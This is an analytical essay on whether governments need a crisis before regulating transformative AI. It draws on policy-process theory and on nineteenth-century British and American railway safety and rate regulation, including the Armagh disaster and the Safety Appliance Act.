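# Does Government Need a Crisis to Act on Transformative AI? The Precedents of the Railroads and the Space Race

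## The claim that government acts on a technology only after a shock

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some AI developers and former officials expect it within years, and governments have to decide when and how to regulate it. One view is that they will do little until forced by a shock, which is a sudden, widely noticed event that changes what a government is willing to do. Supporters of this view often cite two precedents. Railroad companies faced safety laws only after years of fatal accidents, and the United States entered the space race in earnest after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

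In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times podcast episode of 4 March 2025, the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly the special adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House. Buchanan expected something close to AGI within a few years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can.) He argued that safety rules had helped the early railroads to grow. He also quoted John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech at Rice University, because he thinks, as Kennedy did about space, that the United States must lead in the technology if it wants a say in whether people use it well or badly.

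Buchanan added that AI is basically the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Department of Defense did not fund. He said the department had funded earlier ones such as nuclear weapons, space technology, radar, GPS, large-scale aviation, and the early internet and microprocessor. According to him, that funding helped officials understand what engineers were building and gave them some power to steer it, and by default they have neither with AI. If he is right, government has lost one of its usual ways of learning about a technology before it causes trouble, so outside events may matter more.

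Klein said that railroads and electricity took a long time to build, whereas AI might hit the labour market within a very short period. Buchanan called this basically true but expected the effects to reach some firms and sectors well before others.

Neither man said that government needs a crisis before it can act. Buchanan described several steps the Biden administration had taken and attributed none of them to an accident: export controls on advanced chips from October 2022, an executive order in October 2023, a requirement that the top few laboratories share safety-test results, and a voluntary AI Safety Institute. He said that anything robust about AI and jobs would have needed legislation from Congress, which "was just not in the cards at all". The conversation came closest to the claim when Klein described the incoming Trump administration's general view that if something goes wrong,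 government can deal with it afterwards. That is an opinion about what government ought to do, and someone could hold it while believing that governments are able to act early.

### Three versions of the claim

"Governments act only after a shock" can mean three things. The first is that a shock is necessary, so no government regulates a major technology without one. A single clear case of a law that no shock preceded would refute this. The second is that a shock is sufficient, so a law will follow once something bad or startling enough happens. A single large shock with no law after it would refute this. The third is only that a shock makes action more likely or faster. No single case can refute this version, because it compares the probability or timing of laws with and without a shock.

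These differences affect how to plan AI policy. If a shock is necessary, campaigning for a law before one occurs is useful only as preparation. If a shock is sufficient, preparation is hardly needed, because government will respond anyway. If a shock only makes action more likely, early campaigning and preparation could both be worthwhile, and how much effort to put into each depends on how much a shock raises the odds.

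Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI policy scholars, make the weakest version of the claim about AI. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), they write that high-impact shocks have played a key role in AI policy, and they point to incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance. Their examples are the pushback against algorithms used in British visa decisions, a law on AI in job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. They make the claim briefly, do not test it, and list shocks beside political agendas, public discourse and slower social change as things that shape policy. They also think that AI policy is flexible while the field is young and will become harder to change as public perceptions and commercial interests settle. So a person can believe that shocks drive policy and still conclude that the time to work on it is before a shock.

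### Kinds of shock

The strength of the claim also depends on what counts as a shock. In a disaster, the damage is itself a reason to act, as when the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef off Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. A near miss does little damage but shows how much the next accident could do. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases of both kinds and grades the harm from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as too small to measure. A harmless demonstration shows only that somebody can now do something new. Examples include Sputnik and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which the public learned of in 1997.

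A slowly accumulating grievance, such as shippers' complaints about railroad rates, differs from all of these because there is no particular day when everyone notices it. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives the example of opioid deaths, which doctors began to report in the early 2000s and which drew officials' attention as the numbers rose. The line between gradual and sudden is not sharp, however. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster* that bad numbers can pile up so fast that they affect a government much as a sudden event does, as they did in the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

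Writers on AI call such a shock a "warning shot", but they use the term loosely. It usually means an event that makes a larger future danger credible while there is still time to respond. AI Impacts quotes a stricter definition under which only a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones counts, so waiting for a warning shot in that sense would mean waiting for mass casualties.

The claim that government acts only after a shock is easy to refute if only disasters count as shocks, since Sputnik killed no one and still changed American policy. Counting elections, court rulings and years of public grumbling as well makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because a legislature almost never acts without being prompted by something of that sort. The claim is worth testing only if "shock" is defined narrowly enough that some laws could pass without one.

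### How a shock becomes a law

Political scientists were studying how public attention leads to legislation long before AI policy existed. Their starting point is that very few problems reach the top of a government's agenda, out of an almost unlimited number that could (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). The same is true of the solutions a government might consider. Importance alone is not enough to get a problem chosen, nor is effectiveness enough for a solution, so other factors must matter, and a shock may be one of them.

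In his 1984 book on the American federal government, John Kingdon described three mostly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials learn that something is wrong from statistics (which he called indicators), feedback on existing programmes, or a crisis that draws attention to the problem. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups work on proposals, usually for years before anyone important takes notice. They circulate papers, hold hearings, and revise ideas until they look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and the public mood as politicians perceive it.

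A law becomes possible when the three streams come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody has to join them, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They are politicians or advocates who have already been promoting a proposal and see a chance to present it as a solution to the new problem. The window often closes because attention moves to something else. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anybody uses them.

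Kingdon's theory gives shocks a smaller role than the popular claim does, since a shock can help bring about change but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A shock acts only on the problem stream, and when the agenda is crowded, even a major event may fail to hold attention unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Politics can also open a window. Maricopa Community Colleges cite the American tax law of 2017, which passed after an election had given one party the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts even the appointment of a new judge as a change that can set the politics stream moving. The core of the theory, as Hemesath (2025) states it in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, is that change is more likely when a skilled entrepreneur couples the streams in an open window.

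Kingdon predicts that when no proposal is ready, the window closes with nothing done, and those who missed it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". Drafting a major proposal after the event seldom works, because the work takes far longer than attention lasts. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know a solution already exists. If so, the lack of a proposal could itself shorten the window.

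Klein complained of such a shortage in AI. People told him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but gave vague answers when he asked what government should do. He wanted some ideas ready in case of severe job losses. Buchanan answered that it is consistent to see a technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, written by a former employee of Klein's for the newsletter Understanding AI, took up the complaint and asked what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. Buchanan's answer is logically sound, but on Kingdon's theory the lack of a plan would be a handicap if a policy window opened in 2027.

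Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's loose idea of a crisis to the focusing event, which researchers could count. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, and it causes or reveals possible harm to a definable place or group of people. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to settle the matter quietly first. This definition includes near misses but excludes grievances that build slowly. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw. In *After Disaster*, he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some of them changed policy.

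In his account, the event first pushes an issue up the agenda. Interest groups then mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. If people come to see the event as a failure of existing policy, officials look into why it happened and how to prevent a repeat, and what they learn may lead to a new law. An event is more likely to change the agenda than to produce a law. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed the dominant issues in their field, though the effects varied with the event and with who was active in the field. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open a window for policy change, and windows opened instead as experience built up over several events.

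They contrast oil spills with school shootings to show what comes between a shock and government action. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings also draw attention but seldom lead to new laws. The issue is so divisive that each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to drown out the other. Maricopa Community Colleges report that support for stricter gun laws can rise by as much as 20% after a mass shooting, and that public interest generally fades within a month. Harm alone does not explain the difference, since the oil spill killed nobody directly.

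Birkland's theory makes the ready proposal less central than Kingdon's does, but it still implies that a shock will achieve little if the legislature is unprepared. Either attention rises and falls without producing an agreed lesson, or the legislature passes a law with little substance. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. A count of statutes passed after shocks would include these laws as successes.

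Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain a different pattern, in which policy in some fields barely changes for decades and then changes a great deal in a few years. They called this punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. In the quiet decades, a small circle of officials, companies and experts runs the field, an arrangement they called a policy monopoly. A policy image protects this circle. It is a shared understanding of the issue, often as something technical and dull that outsiders can leave alone. The circle defuses complaints with small adjustments.

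Policy begins to change when the image of an issue changes. Cairney and Zahariadis use the example of tobacco, which over five decades people have seen as a popular product that brings in jobs and taxes, as something harmful that individuals are free to use, as a danger to the public, and as part of an epidemic. Different images draw different people into the argument. Critics who get nowhere with the agency in charge can describe the problem differently and take it to a court, a different committee or another level of government. As each newcomer joins, the issue looks more worth joining to others, so attention keeps growing until the monopoly breaks. New institutions follow, and these too may last for decades.

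This process can start with a disaster, a court ruling (which scholars in this tradition count as a shock) or a patient campaign. Baumgartner and Jones put less weight on the stock of ready ideas than Kingdon did, so any account of what happens when the monopoly breaks and nobody has a proposal is partly inference. The incumbents, who know the field best, might supply the new rules, or the legislature might create an agency and leave the hard choices to it. If neither happens, interest fades and the old circle stays in control, but the monopoly would be easier to break next time because its image has been somewhat damaged.

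### Why a list of laws that followed disasters proves little

Advocates of the shock claim usually cite a list of accidents that were each followed by a statute. Whoever compiles such a list starts with famous laws, or with famous disasters that led to laws, so it includes only cases with both a shock and a law. It omits shocks that led to no law, laws passed without a shock, and cases with neither.

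| | A law followed | No law followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Shock** | A: the Exxon Valdez spill and the Oil Pollution Act | B: most American school shootings |
| **No shock** | C: perhaps the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 | D: most problems in most years |

A shock is necessary only if cell C is empty, and sufficient only if cell B is. It makes a law more likely if A/(A+B), the share of shocks followed by a law, is greater than C/(C+D), the share of comparable quiet cases in which a law passed. Suppose a historian lists 20 laws that followed disasters. The list would be the same whether there were 25 disasters, 80% of which were followed by laws, or 400, of which 5% were. In the second case, if legislatures also passed laws on 5% of similar problems in quiet periods, the disasters made laws no more likely.

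Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by starting with countries rather than laws. They studied 85 countries that had scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities under the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe natural disasters, by their own historical standard, did not improve their scores more than other countries between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, both before and after adjusting for income, starting scores and type of hazard. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than was normal for them, but Chile reported one of the larger improvements in the sample and Japan reported almost none.

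This is good evidence that a shock is not sufficient for government action, but weaker evidence against the idea that shocks make action more likely. The countries scored themselves, though the researchers checked two countries' scores for validity. Nearly every country has some disasters, so the study could only compare countries that had more with countries that had fewer. Floods and storms are also more familiar than a new technology's first major accident. About three quarters of the countries reported progress, including many with fewer disasters than usual, which may suggest that governments can act without a shock. A defender of the claim that a shock is necessary could reply that governments adopted the Hyogo plan in January 2005, weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami, though they had scheduled the conference before the tsunami.

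That reply points to a second weakness in the usual argument. With enough events to choose from, somebody can find a shock before any law. Stix and Maas credit the groundwork for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to a community of technical and social scientists who spent years persuading American officials and maintaining contact with Soviet colleagues. The treaty could count as a rule made without a shock, or as a response to the Cuban missile crisis ten years earlier. Unless the analyst decides in advance how long after a shock a rule can still be attributed to it, cell C will always look empty.

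Even when a policy closely follows a shock, the shock may not have caused it. AI Impacts lists both "mad cow" disease, which reached humans in 1995, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep as contributing to European restrictions on genetically modified crops. The cattle disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, and Dolly harmed nobody. Both may have fed a general distrust, but it is hard to know how much either event contributed, or whether the opposition would have grown without them.

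### The three delays

How long people lived with a danger matters, as well as whether a law followed a shock. That time is the sum of three delays, which can be measured for cases as different as train brakes and moon rockets. The trigger delay runs from a technology's first wide use to whatever prompts a law. The legislative delay runs from that trigger to the law. The enforcement delay runs from the law to when it changes what people do.

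American rules on medical experiments show how the measure works. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, even after a treatment became available. The public learned of the study in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, a legislative delay of two years. The Belmont Report, with principles meant to guide the new review boards, followed in 1978, so at least part of the enforcement delay also lasted years. The trigger delay was by far the longest, and the men suffered most of the harm during it.

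Dating the trigger takes judgement. Two other scandals preceded Tuskegee: the deliberate infection of mentally ill children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, exposed in 1971, and the injection of live cancer cells into elderly patients in New York, exposed in 1964. The legislative delay is three years if counted from Willowbrook and ten if counted from the New York case. Where no shock occurred, the trigger may be an official report, a court ruling or an organised campaign, and its date is even less certain.

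A short gap between a shock and a law can also make government seem to act faster than it did. Congress passed a law nearly a year and a half after the Exxon Valdez spill, but it had been arguing over oil spill bills long before, and the spill ended the deadlock. The law also phased in double hulls for tankers instead of requiring them at once.

The claim that shocks make governments act faster is mostly about the legislative delay. Enforcement depends on inspectors, budgets and courts, which a burst of public attention may or may not provide. If a government waits for a shock before acting, the trigger delay lasts until one happens.

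## Railway accidents and safety law in Britain and the United States, 1830–1900

Passenger railways spread in Britain after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and in the United States soon afterwards. The British case seems at first to fit the claim that government waits for a disaster before it acts, since Parliament passed a major safety law 79 days after a train full of children crashed at Armagh in 1889. The main American safety law, passed in 1893, fits that claim much less well.

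### The hazards and the remedies

Early railways kept trains apart by time, with a station waiting some minutes after one train left before sending the next. If the first train slowed or broke down, the second could run into it. Block signalling divides the line into sections and allows only one train in each at a time. The signalman at one end of a section may not admit a train until the signalman at the far end has telegraphed that the previous one has left. Companies often combined this with interlocking, mechanical locks that prevent a signalman from showing a clear signal while the points (the movable rails at a junction) are set for a conflicting route.

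On early trains the driver could brake only the engine and its tender, and guards turned hand brakes on a few vehicles when he whistled. A continuous brake works on the whole train through a pipe running from vehicle to vehicle. With the simple vacuum brake, the driver applied the brakes by sucking air out of the pipe. If the train broke in two, no vacuum could form in the open pipe, and the detached vehicles had only their hand brakes. In an automatic brake, vacuum or compressed air in the pipe keeps the brakes off, and each vehicle has its own reservoir to power its brakes. Any break in the pipe puts the brakes on, so both halves of a divided train stop.

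American freight cars were joined with a link and pin. A brakeman stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a slot, and dropped a pin through it. If he mistimed this, he could lose fingers or a hand, or the cars could crush him. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a safer coupler with hooked iron "knuckles" that closed around each other when two cars met. Later versions let a man release them with a lever at the side of the car. British goods wagons were joined with chains between pairs of side buffers, and the buffers could crush the men who fastened the chains.

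### British inspectors with little power to compel

Parliament began regulating railways nationally with the *Railway Regulation Act 1840*. Companies had to notify the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce, before opening a line, and the Board could appoint inspectors. The first inspector was Sir Frederick Smith of the Royal Engineers, according to the LMS Society. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* also allowed the Board to postpone the opening of a line that an inspector considered dangerous.

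Once a line was open, the inspectors had much less power. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* allowed them to investigate the causes of accidents but denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". When Francis Channing, a Liberal member of Parliament, introduced a railway safety bill in 1886, he said that the inspectors' recommendations had no legal force (Hansard, *Bill 97 Second Reading*). He added that the North British Railway had ignored repeated warnings about the lack of block working on its branch lines in Fife, where fatal accidents kept happening. The Board sometimes held up a company's other business in Parliament until the company agreed to fit safety equipment on its old lines.

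Otherwise, governments relied on publicity and the cost of compensation to make railways safer. Companies had to report how far they had adopted block working, interlocking and continuous brakes, but Channing considered some of these returns untrustworthy. The Somerset and Dorset Railway, for example, reported that it worked a single line on the block system, but after a fatal accident it emerged that an official in Bath had been arranging by telegraph where trains should pass. By Channing's figures, compensation for injuries came to less than 1% of companies' working expenses, so it gave them little reason to spend money on prevention.

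The remedies were already familiar. A Royal Commission that sat from 1874 to 1877 had recommended wider powers for the Board. In August 1877, after trials of rival brakes at Newark, the Board sent the companies a circular describing what an effective brake should do, including applying itself if a train divided. Joseph Chamberlain, then the minister in charge of the Board, proposed the wider powers in an 1884 bill, and Channing's bill proposed them again. Neither bill became law, and a crash at Penistone in 1884, which killed 24 people after a vacuum brake failed, did not lead to a law either.

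### Armagh and the Act of 1889

On 12 June 1889, a train left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with a Sunday school party bound for the seaside. General Hutchinson, who investigated for the Board of Trade, described the accident in its *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*. The driver had expected 13 vehicles and at first objected to taking 15, but then decided that he could manage. His engine stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long slope. A company official named Elliott decided to take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. Dividing the train disconnected the brake pipe, so only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels held the rear part on the hill. As the front part tried to start, it moved back slightly and bumped the rear part, which rolled away.

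The runaway vehicles travelled about a mile and a half and probably reached 40 miles an hour before they hit an ordinary passenger train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. When Hutchinson reported on 8 July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 had been hurt. Lurgan Ancestry's *The Armagh Rail Disaster of 1889* gives a later count of 80 dead. Staff had locked carriage doors to keep the children in, which probably stopped some passengers from getting out before the vehicles gathered speed.

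Hutchinson, who held Elliott most responsible, repeated the climb with the same engine, a similar train and an experienced driver, and the train reached the top easily. He also found that the hand brake could hold the ten vehicles if applied properly. Even so, he concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision, because it would have stopped the rear vehicles when the train was divided, whatever mistakes the staff made. Block working would have kept the second train at Armagh station, so any collision would have been much less severe.

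The line had neither safeguard because both were voluntary on existing railways. It opened in 1864, before the Board required block working on new lines, and nobody had introduced block working since. The Great Northern of Ireland, which ran the line, used block working on only 23 of its 518 miles, according to Hansard, and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. After a collision in 1878, Hutchinson had told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company's secretary replied that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake. The company was still using that brake 11 years later, as the minister confirmed in Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*.

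Six days after the Armagh crash, Channing asked the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, to bring forward legislation he had already promised. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach replied that he would consider a bill that session if Hutchinson's findings pointed to the brake. He introduced one on 15 July, a week after Hutchinson reported. Hansard shows that on 23 July a single objection in the Commons was enough to postpone it, because little time remained in the session. Hicks Beach replaced it on 30 July with a narrower bill, which became law on 30 August, 79 days after the accident and 12 years to the day after the Board issued its brake circular.

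The quick passage owed a lot to those 12 years of preparation. Inspectors had recommended automatic brakes in their reports on hundreds of accidents. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* largely turned their advice into legal powers over block working, interlocking and brakes. It required brakes to act instantly, apply themselves if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use, and be durable. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour told the House of Lords that several brakes in regular use met all these conditions, so the Board did not need to prescribe one by name.

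Most of the industry also had little to lose from the law, since about 60% of English rolling stock already had brakes that met the Board's conditions by June 1889. Lord Balfour presented the law as extra pressure on companies that had fallen behind. Companies could issue new debentures to pay for the work and give these lenders priority over existing ones. The Armagh accident probably brought the law forward, since Parliament had failed to pass the same powers in 1884 and 1886. But it is hard to know by how much, because Hicks Beach had promised legislation before the accident.

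In the rush to pass a bill before the session ended, Parliament also left out most of the protection for railway workers. Hicks Beach's first bill included a clause on safer couplings, but he dropped it after strong opposition. In the debate on the second bill, reported in Hansard, one member blamed the loss of the clause on the owners of private wagons more than on the railway companies. He said the clause was what had made the bill valuable to railway workers, because goods wagons crushed so many of them every year. Several members also wanted limits on working hours, but the Act only required companies to report overtime. The accident had drawn attention to the danger to passengers, and Parliament did not give the Board broader powers to protect workers until 1900.

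Enforcement was slower than the passage of the law. The Act let the Board order a company to install the equipment after hearing its case, rather than directly requiring every company to do so. The Board could ask a separate body, the Railway and Canal Commission, to enforce the order. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons in August 1890 that difficulties with trains carrying both passengers and goods were still holding up orders to many of the principal companies. The Armagh company had given assurances but had not yet received its order. Hicks Beach insisted that companies were generally preparing to comply anyway. After a collision on the Highland Railway in autumn 1892, an inspector wrote that the brake order would come fully into force there "very shortly", as quoted in Hansard. The enforcement delay on that railway was therefore more than three years, while the legislative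 delay was 79 days, or 12 years if counted from the brake circular.

### Ashtabula and the American law of 1893

The United States had a comparable disaster much earlier and did not pass a federal safety law in response. On 29 December 1876, an iron bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under an express passenger train during a snowstorm. The cars fell into the river gorge and caught fire, and about 92 people died. Investigators blamed the railroad company for the bridge's poor design and inadequate inspection.

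The responses probably differed for several reasons. Congress had no railway inspectors who had spent years recommending a remedy, and it left most railway safety to the states and the companies. The bridge's design was also unusual, so the accident did not show that every railroad lacked a particular device. Ashtabula is evidence that a shock is not enough to make a government act. It does not by itself show that preparation explains the response to Armagh, because the two countries divided power over railways so differently.

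Congress acted in 1893, after a long campaign over the steady deaths and injuries among railway workers. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former army chaplain, began campaigning in the 1870s after he saw a brakeman lose fingers while coupling cars. He wrote to newspapers, lobbied railroad managers, and became a state railroad commissioner in 1883. He pressed for trials of air brakes on long freight trains, then for an Iowa law and a federal one. Railway unions supported the campaign.

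The campaigners also had annual casualty figures from the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency that Congress had created in 1887 mainly to regulate rates. In the year to June 1889, one trainman in 117 died at work and one in 12 was injured. President Benjamin Harrison repeatedly asked Congress for a safety law. In his message of December 1892, he reported that 2,660 railway employees had died and 26,140 had been injured in the year to June 1891. Coupling and uncoupling cars accounted for nearly 16% of the deaths and over 36% of the injuries.

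Hansard records Channing telling the Commons in 1886 that several states had already made companies adopt some kind of safety coupling by a fixed date. State laws were of limited use because freight cars crossed state lines and had to couple with other companies' cars. Harrison reported that railroads were using 47 styles of coupler. A solution was available by then. The Master Car Builders' Association, a trade body, had adopted the Janney type as its standard in 1887, and trials in 1886 and 1887 had led to an air brake that worked well on long freight trains.

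Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. It required automatic couplers that men could release without going between the cars, and enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using hand brakes. Companies had until 1 January 1898 to comply. The Commission extended the deadline to 1 January 1900 and then to 1 August 1900, so brakemen waited more than seven years for the law's full protection.

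According to the Commission, coupling accidents killed 433 railroad employees and injured 11,277 in the year to June 1893. In the year to June 1901, nearly all of which fell after the final deadline, they killed 198 and injured 2,768, although the railroads employed over a fifth more people. The law was probably not the only cause of this decline. Some companies had started fitting automatic couplers before 1893, and coupling deaths fell sharply in 1893–94, when a depression reduced traffic. Total deaths among railroad employees fell only from 2,727 to 2,675 over the same eight years, because brakes and couplers left many other dangers in place.

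The contents of the Safety Appliance Act match the campaign over railway workers' safety much more closely than they match any passenger disaster. A defender of the shock claim could point to train wrecks in the years before the law, such as the one at Chatsworth, Illinois, which killed about 80 people in 1887. But that train ran onto a burned trestle, and automatic couplers on freight cars would not have helped. If a shock has to be a sudden event, the Act is good evidence that government can act without one.

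### Did safety standards make the American railroads?

Buchanan told Klein that the White House had studied the early railroads closely and discussed them with President Biden. He said crashes and deaths put people off travelling by rail until block signals, air brakes and a standard gauge (the distance between the rails) "made the American railroad system in the late 1800s". He also credited policy on safety standards "to some degree". He used the example to argue that safety and opportunity need not conflict, though he accepted that some regulation goes too far.

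The American rail network grew from about 30,000 miles in 1860 to more than 160,000 in 1890, three years before the Safety Appliance Act. Accidents may have kept some passengers away, but they did not prevent this expansion. The timing limits how much of the growth federal safety law can explain, and companies introduced much of the technology themselves.

| Measure | What companies did | What federal law did by 1900 |
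|---|---|---|
| Standard gauge | Southern companies converted their tracks together in 1886 | Set the gauge of the first transcontinental line in 1863, but no general standard |
| Block signals | Some companies installed them, mainly on busy lines | No general requirement |
| Air brakes on passenger trains | Major companies widely adopted them before 1893 | Required a practice that was already common |
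| Air brakes on freight trains | Adopted them more slowly | Required enough of them to control each train |
| Automatic couplers on freight cars | Agreed a standard in 1887, but converted only some cars | Required them on all cars in interstate traffic |

Gauge was mainly a commercial matter. Many Southern railroads had rails five feet apart, so freight cars from most of the North could not run on them without a change of wheels. Over about two days around 1 June 1886, crews moved one rail inward on more than 11,000 miles of track. The companies had agreed on the change among themselves because each would benefit from easier traffic with its neighbours.

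Air brakes had commercial benefits too, since they let companies run heavier and faster trains. In AMSEcast's *The History of the American Railroad with Albert Churella* (2025), Churella, a historian, discusses how the air brake and the knuckle coupler improved both safety and efficiency. The economic historian Mark Aldrich argues more broadly in *Death Rode the Rails* (2006) that economic conditions at first encouraged American companies to build cheap and dangerous lines, and that markets, technology and public pressure only later made it worthwhile to adopt improvements that raised both safety and productivity.

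This supports Buchanan's view that safety technology can help an industry grow, but it suggests that legislation played a smaller part than his example might imply. The law mattered most for freight equipment. An automatic coupler was much less useful when the next car still had a link and pin, so a company that converted early gained little until others did the same. Brakemen injured during the delay also bore much of the loss themselves, because courts often ruled that workers had accepted the risks of the job. The Act's common deadline gave every company a reason to convert. Under the Act, a worker injured by illegal equipment was no longer considered to have accepted the risk merely by staying in the job.

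## The regulation of American railroad rates, 1862–1906

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to deal with railroad rates, although the commission's casualty figures later helped to pass the Safety Appliance Act. Farmers and merchants had been campaigning against the rates for about 20 years. No disaster prompted Congress to act, and the law creating the commission came just after a Supreme Court ruling.

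### Subsidy before regulation

Congress subsidised railroads long before it regulated their rates. On 1 July 1862, Abraham Lincoln signed the Pacific Railway Act, which authorised two companies to build a line between the Missouri River and California. The government gave them ten square miles of public land for each mile of track, and Congress doubled the grant in 1864. The government also lent them bonds worth $16,000 to $48,000 a mile, depending on the terrain.

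Politicians had discussed a Pacific railroad since the 1840s, but Northern and Southern members of Congress could not agree on a route. When the Southern states seceded, most of their members left and the deadlock ended. The Civil War also let supporters make a new argument that the line would tie California to the Union and carry troops. In Kingdon's terms, the war opened a window in the politics stream for an already familiar proposal. This shock led the government to promote railroads 25 years before it regulated their rates.

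The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 let Congress reduce unreasonable fares on the new transcontinental line if net earnings exceeded 10% of the cost of building it, but this power covered no other railroad. In 1872 the New York Sun reported that insiders at the Union Pacific, one of the two companies building the line, had overpaid their own construction firm, Crédit Mobilier, and sold the firm's shares cheaply to members of Congress. The House censured two of its members the next year. The scandal increased distrust of the railroads but did not lead to a federal law on rates.

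### Why a shorter journey could cost more

Many shippers paid more to send goods a short distance than others paid to send them farther along the same line. One example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886). The company charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. On the same day it charged $65, two thirds more, for the same weight and class of freight from Gilman, which is 86 miles nearer to New York.

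Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in their edition of the ruling, explain that railroads competed fiercely on long routes across the country but often had a monopoly on the short branches. To see why this could produce such prices, suppose that crew, fuel and handling cost the company $30 for a car from Peoria and $28 for one from Gilman. The company also owes interest on its track, however few trains it runs. Rival lines in Peoria will take the car for $40, so the company charges $39 and has $9 left to put towards the interest. Gilman has no other line, so the company charges $65 and has $37 left. (The two prices are real, and the other figures are invented.)

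Gilman's shippers were in effect paying most of the interest on a railroad that their competitors in Peoria also used. The company could reply that the $9 from Peoria was better than nothing, and that without it Gilman would have to cover the whole cost of the track. The argument lasted so long partly because both points were correct.

Shippers' two other main complaints were about rebates and pools. Rebates were secret refunds that railroads gave to large customers such as Standard Oil, so small firms paid more for the same service. Pools were agreements among competing railroads to share traffic or revenue so that none gained by cutting prices.

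### The Granger laws and Munn v. Illinois

The states acted first. In 1870 Illinois adopted a constitution that required its legislature to pass laws against unfair railroad rates. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) examines this decision. The legislature passed a law against unjust discrimination in April 1871 and replaced it in May 1873. Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa also regulated rates. Iowa's 1874 law set the rates directly (Poole and Rosenthal, 1994, *Congress and Railroad Regulation*). People called these the Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' association founded in 1867, although merchants in river towns and other groups had also campaigned for them.

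The railroads argued that no legislature had the right to limit their charges. The Supreme Court rejected this in March 1877 in Munn v. Illinois, a case about grain warehouses in Chicago. Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that a state may regulate the prices of a private business that the public has to rely on. Justice Stephen Field argued in dissent that such regulation in effect confiscated private property, according to a lecture outline on Voteview, a website about congressional voting. On the same day the Court upheld state laws on railroad rates, ruling that until Congress acted, a state could regulate railroads within its borders even if this indirectly affected people elsewhere.

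### The panic of 1873 and the strike of 1877

Two events in these years were sudden and widely noticed enough to count as shocks. In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough railroad bonds, and the depression that followed lasted until 1879. In July 1877, railroad workers in West Virginia stopped trains after a wage cut. The strike spread to Pittsburgh, Chicago and other cities. About 100 people died, and President Rutherford Hayes sent federal troops.

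The movement for regulation began before the panic. Illinois had already passed both of its laws, and the Senate had decided in December 1872 to set up a committee on the cost of transport to the coast. The panic may have added to the pressure in 1874, when Iowa and Wisconsin passed their laws and the House passed a bill, named after George McCrary of Iowa, for a federal commission that would set maximum rates. The Senate did not pass the bill. The depression then worked against regulation, because railroads stopped building new lines and blamed the Granger laws. Minnesota repealed its rate controls in 1875, Wisconsin in 1876 and Iowa in 1878.

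The strike seems to have mattered less for rates. The strikers wanted higher wages, which had little to do with what a farmer in Gilman paid, and the authorities responded mostly with troops and stronger state militias. Some historians trace the Interstate Commerce Act to a bill from 1876, a year before the strike. James Hopkins of Pittsburgh introduced it for a group of independent oil producers, according to *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history from the Mises Institute. Congress did not pass a law on rates until more than nine years after the strike.

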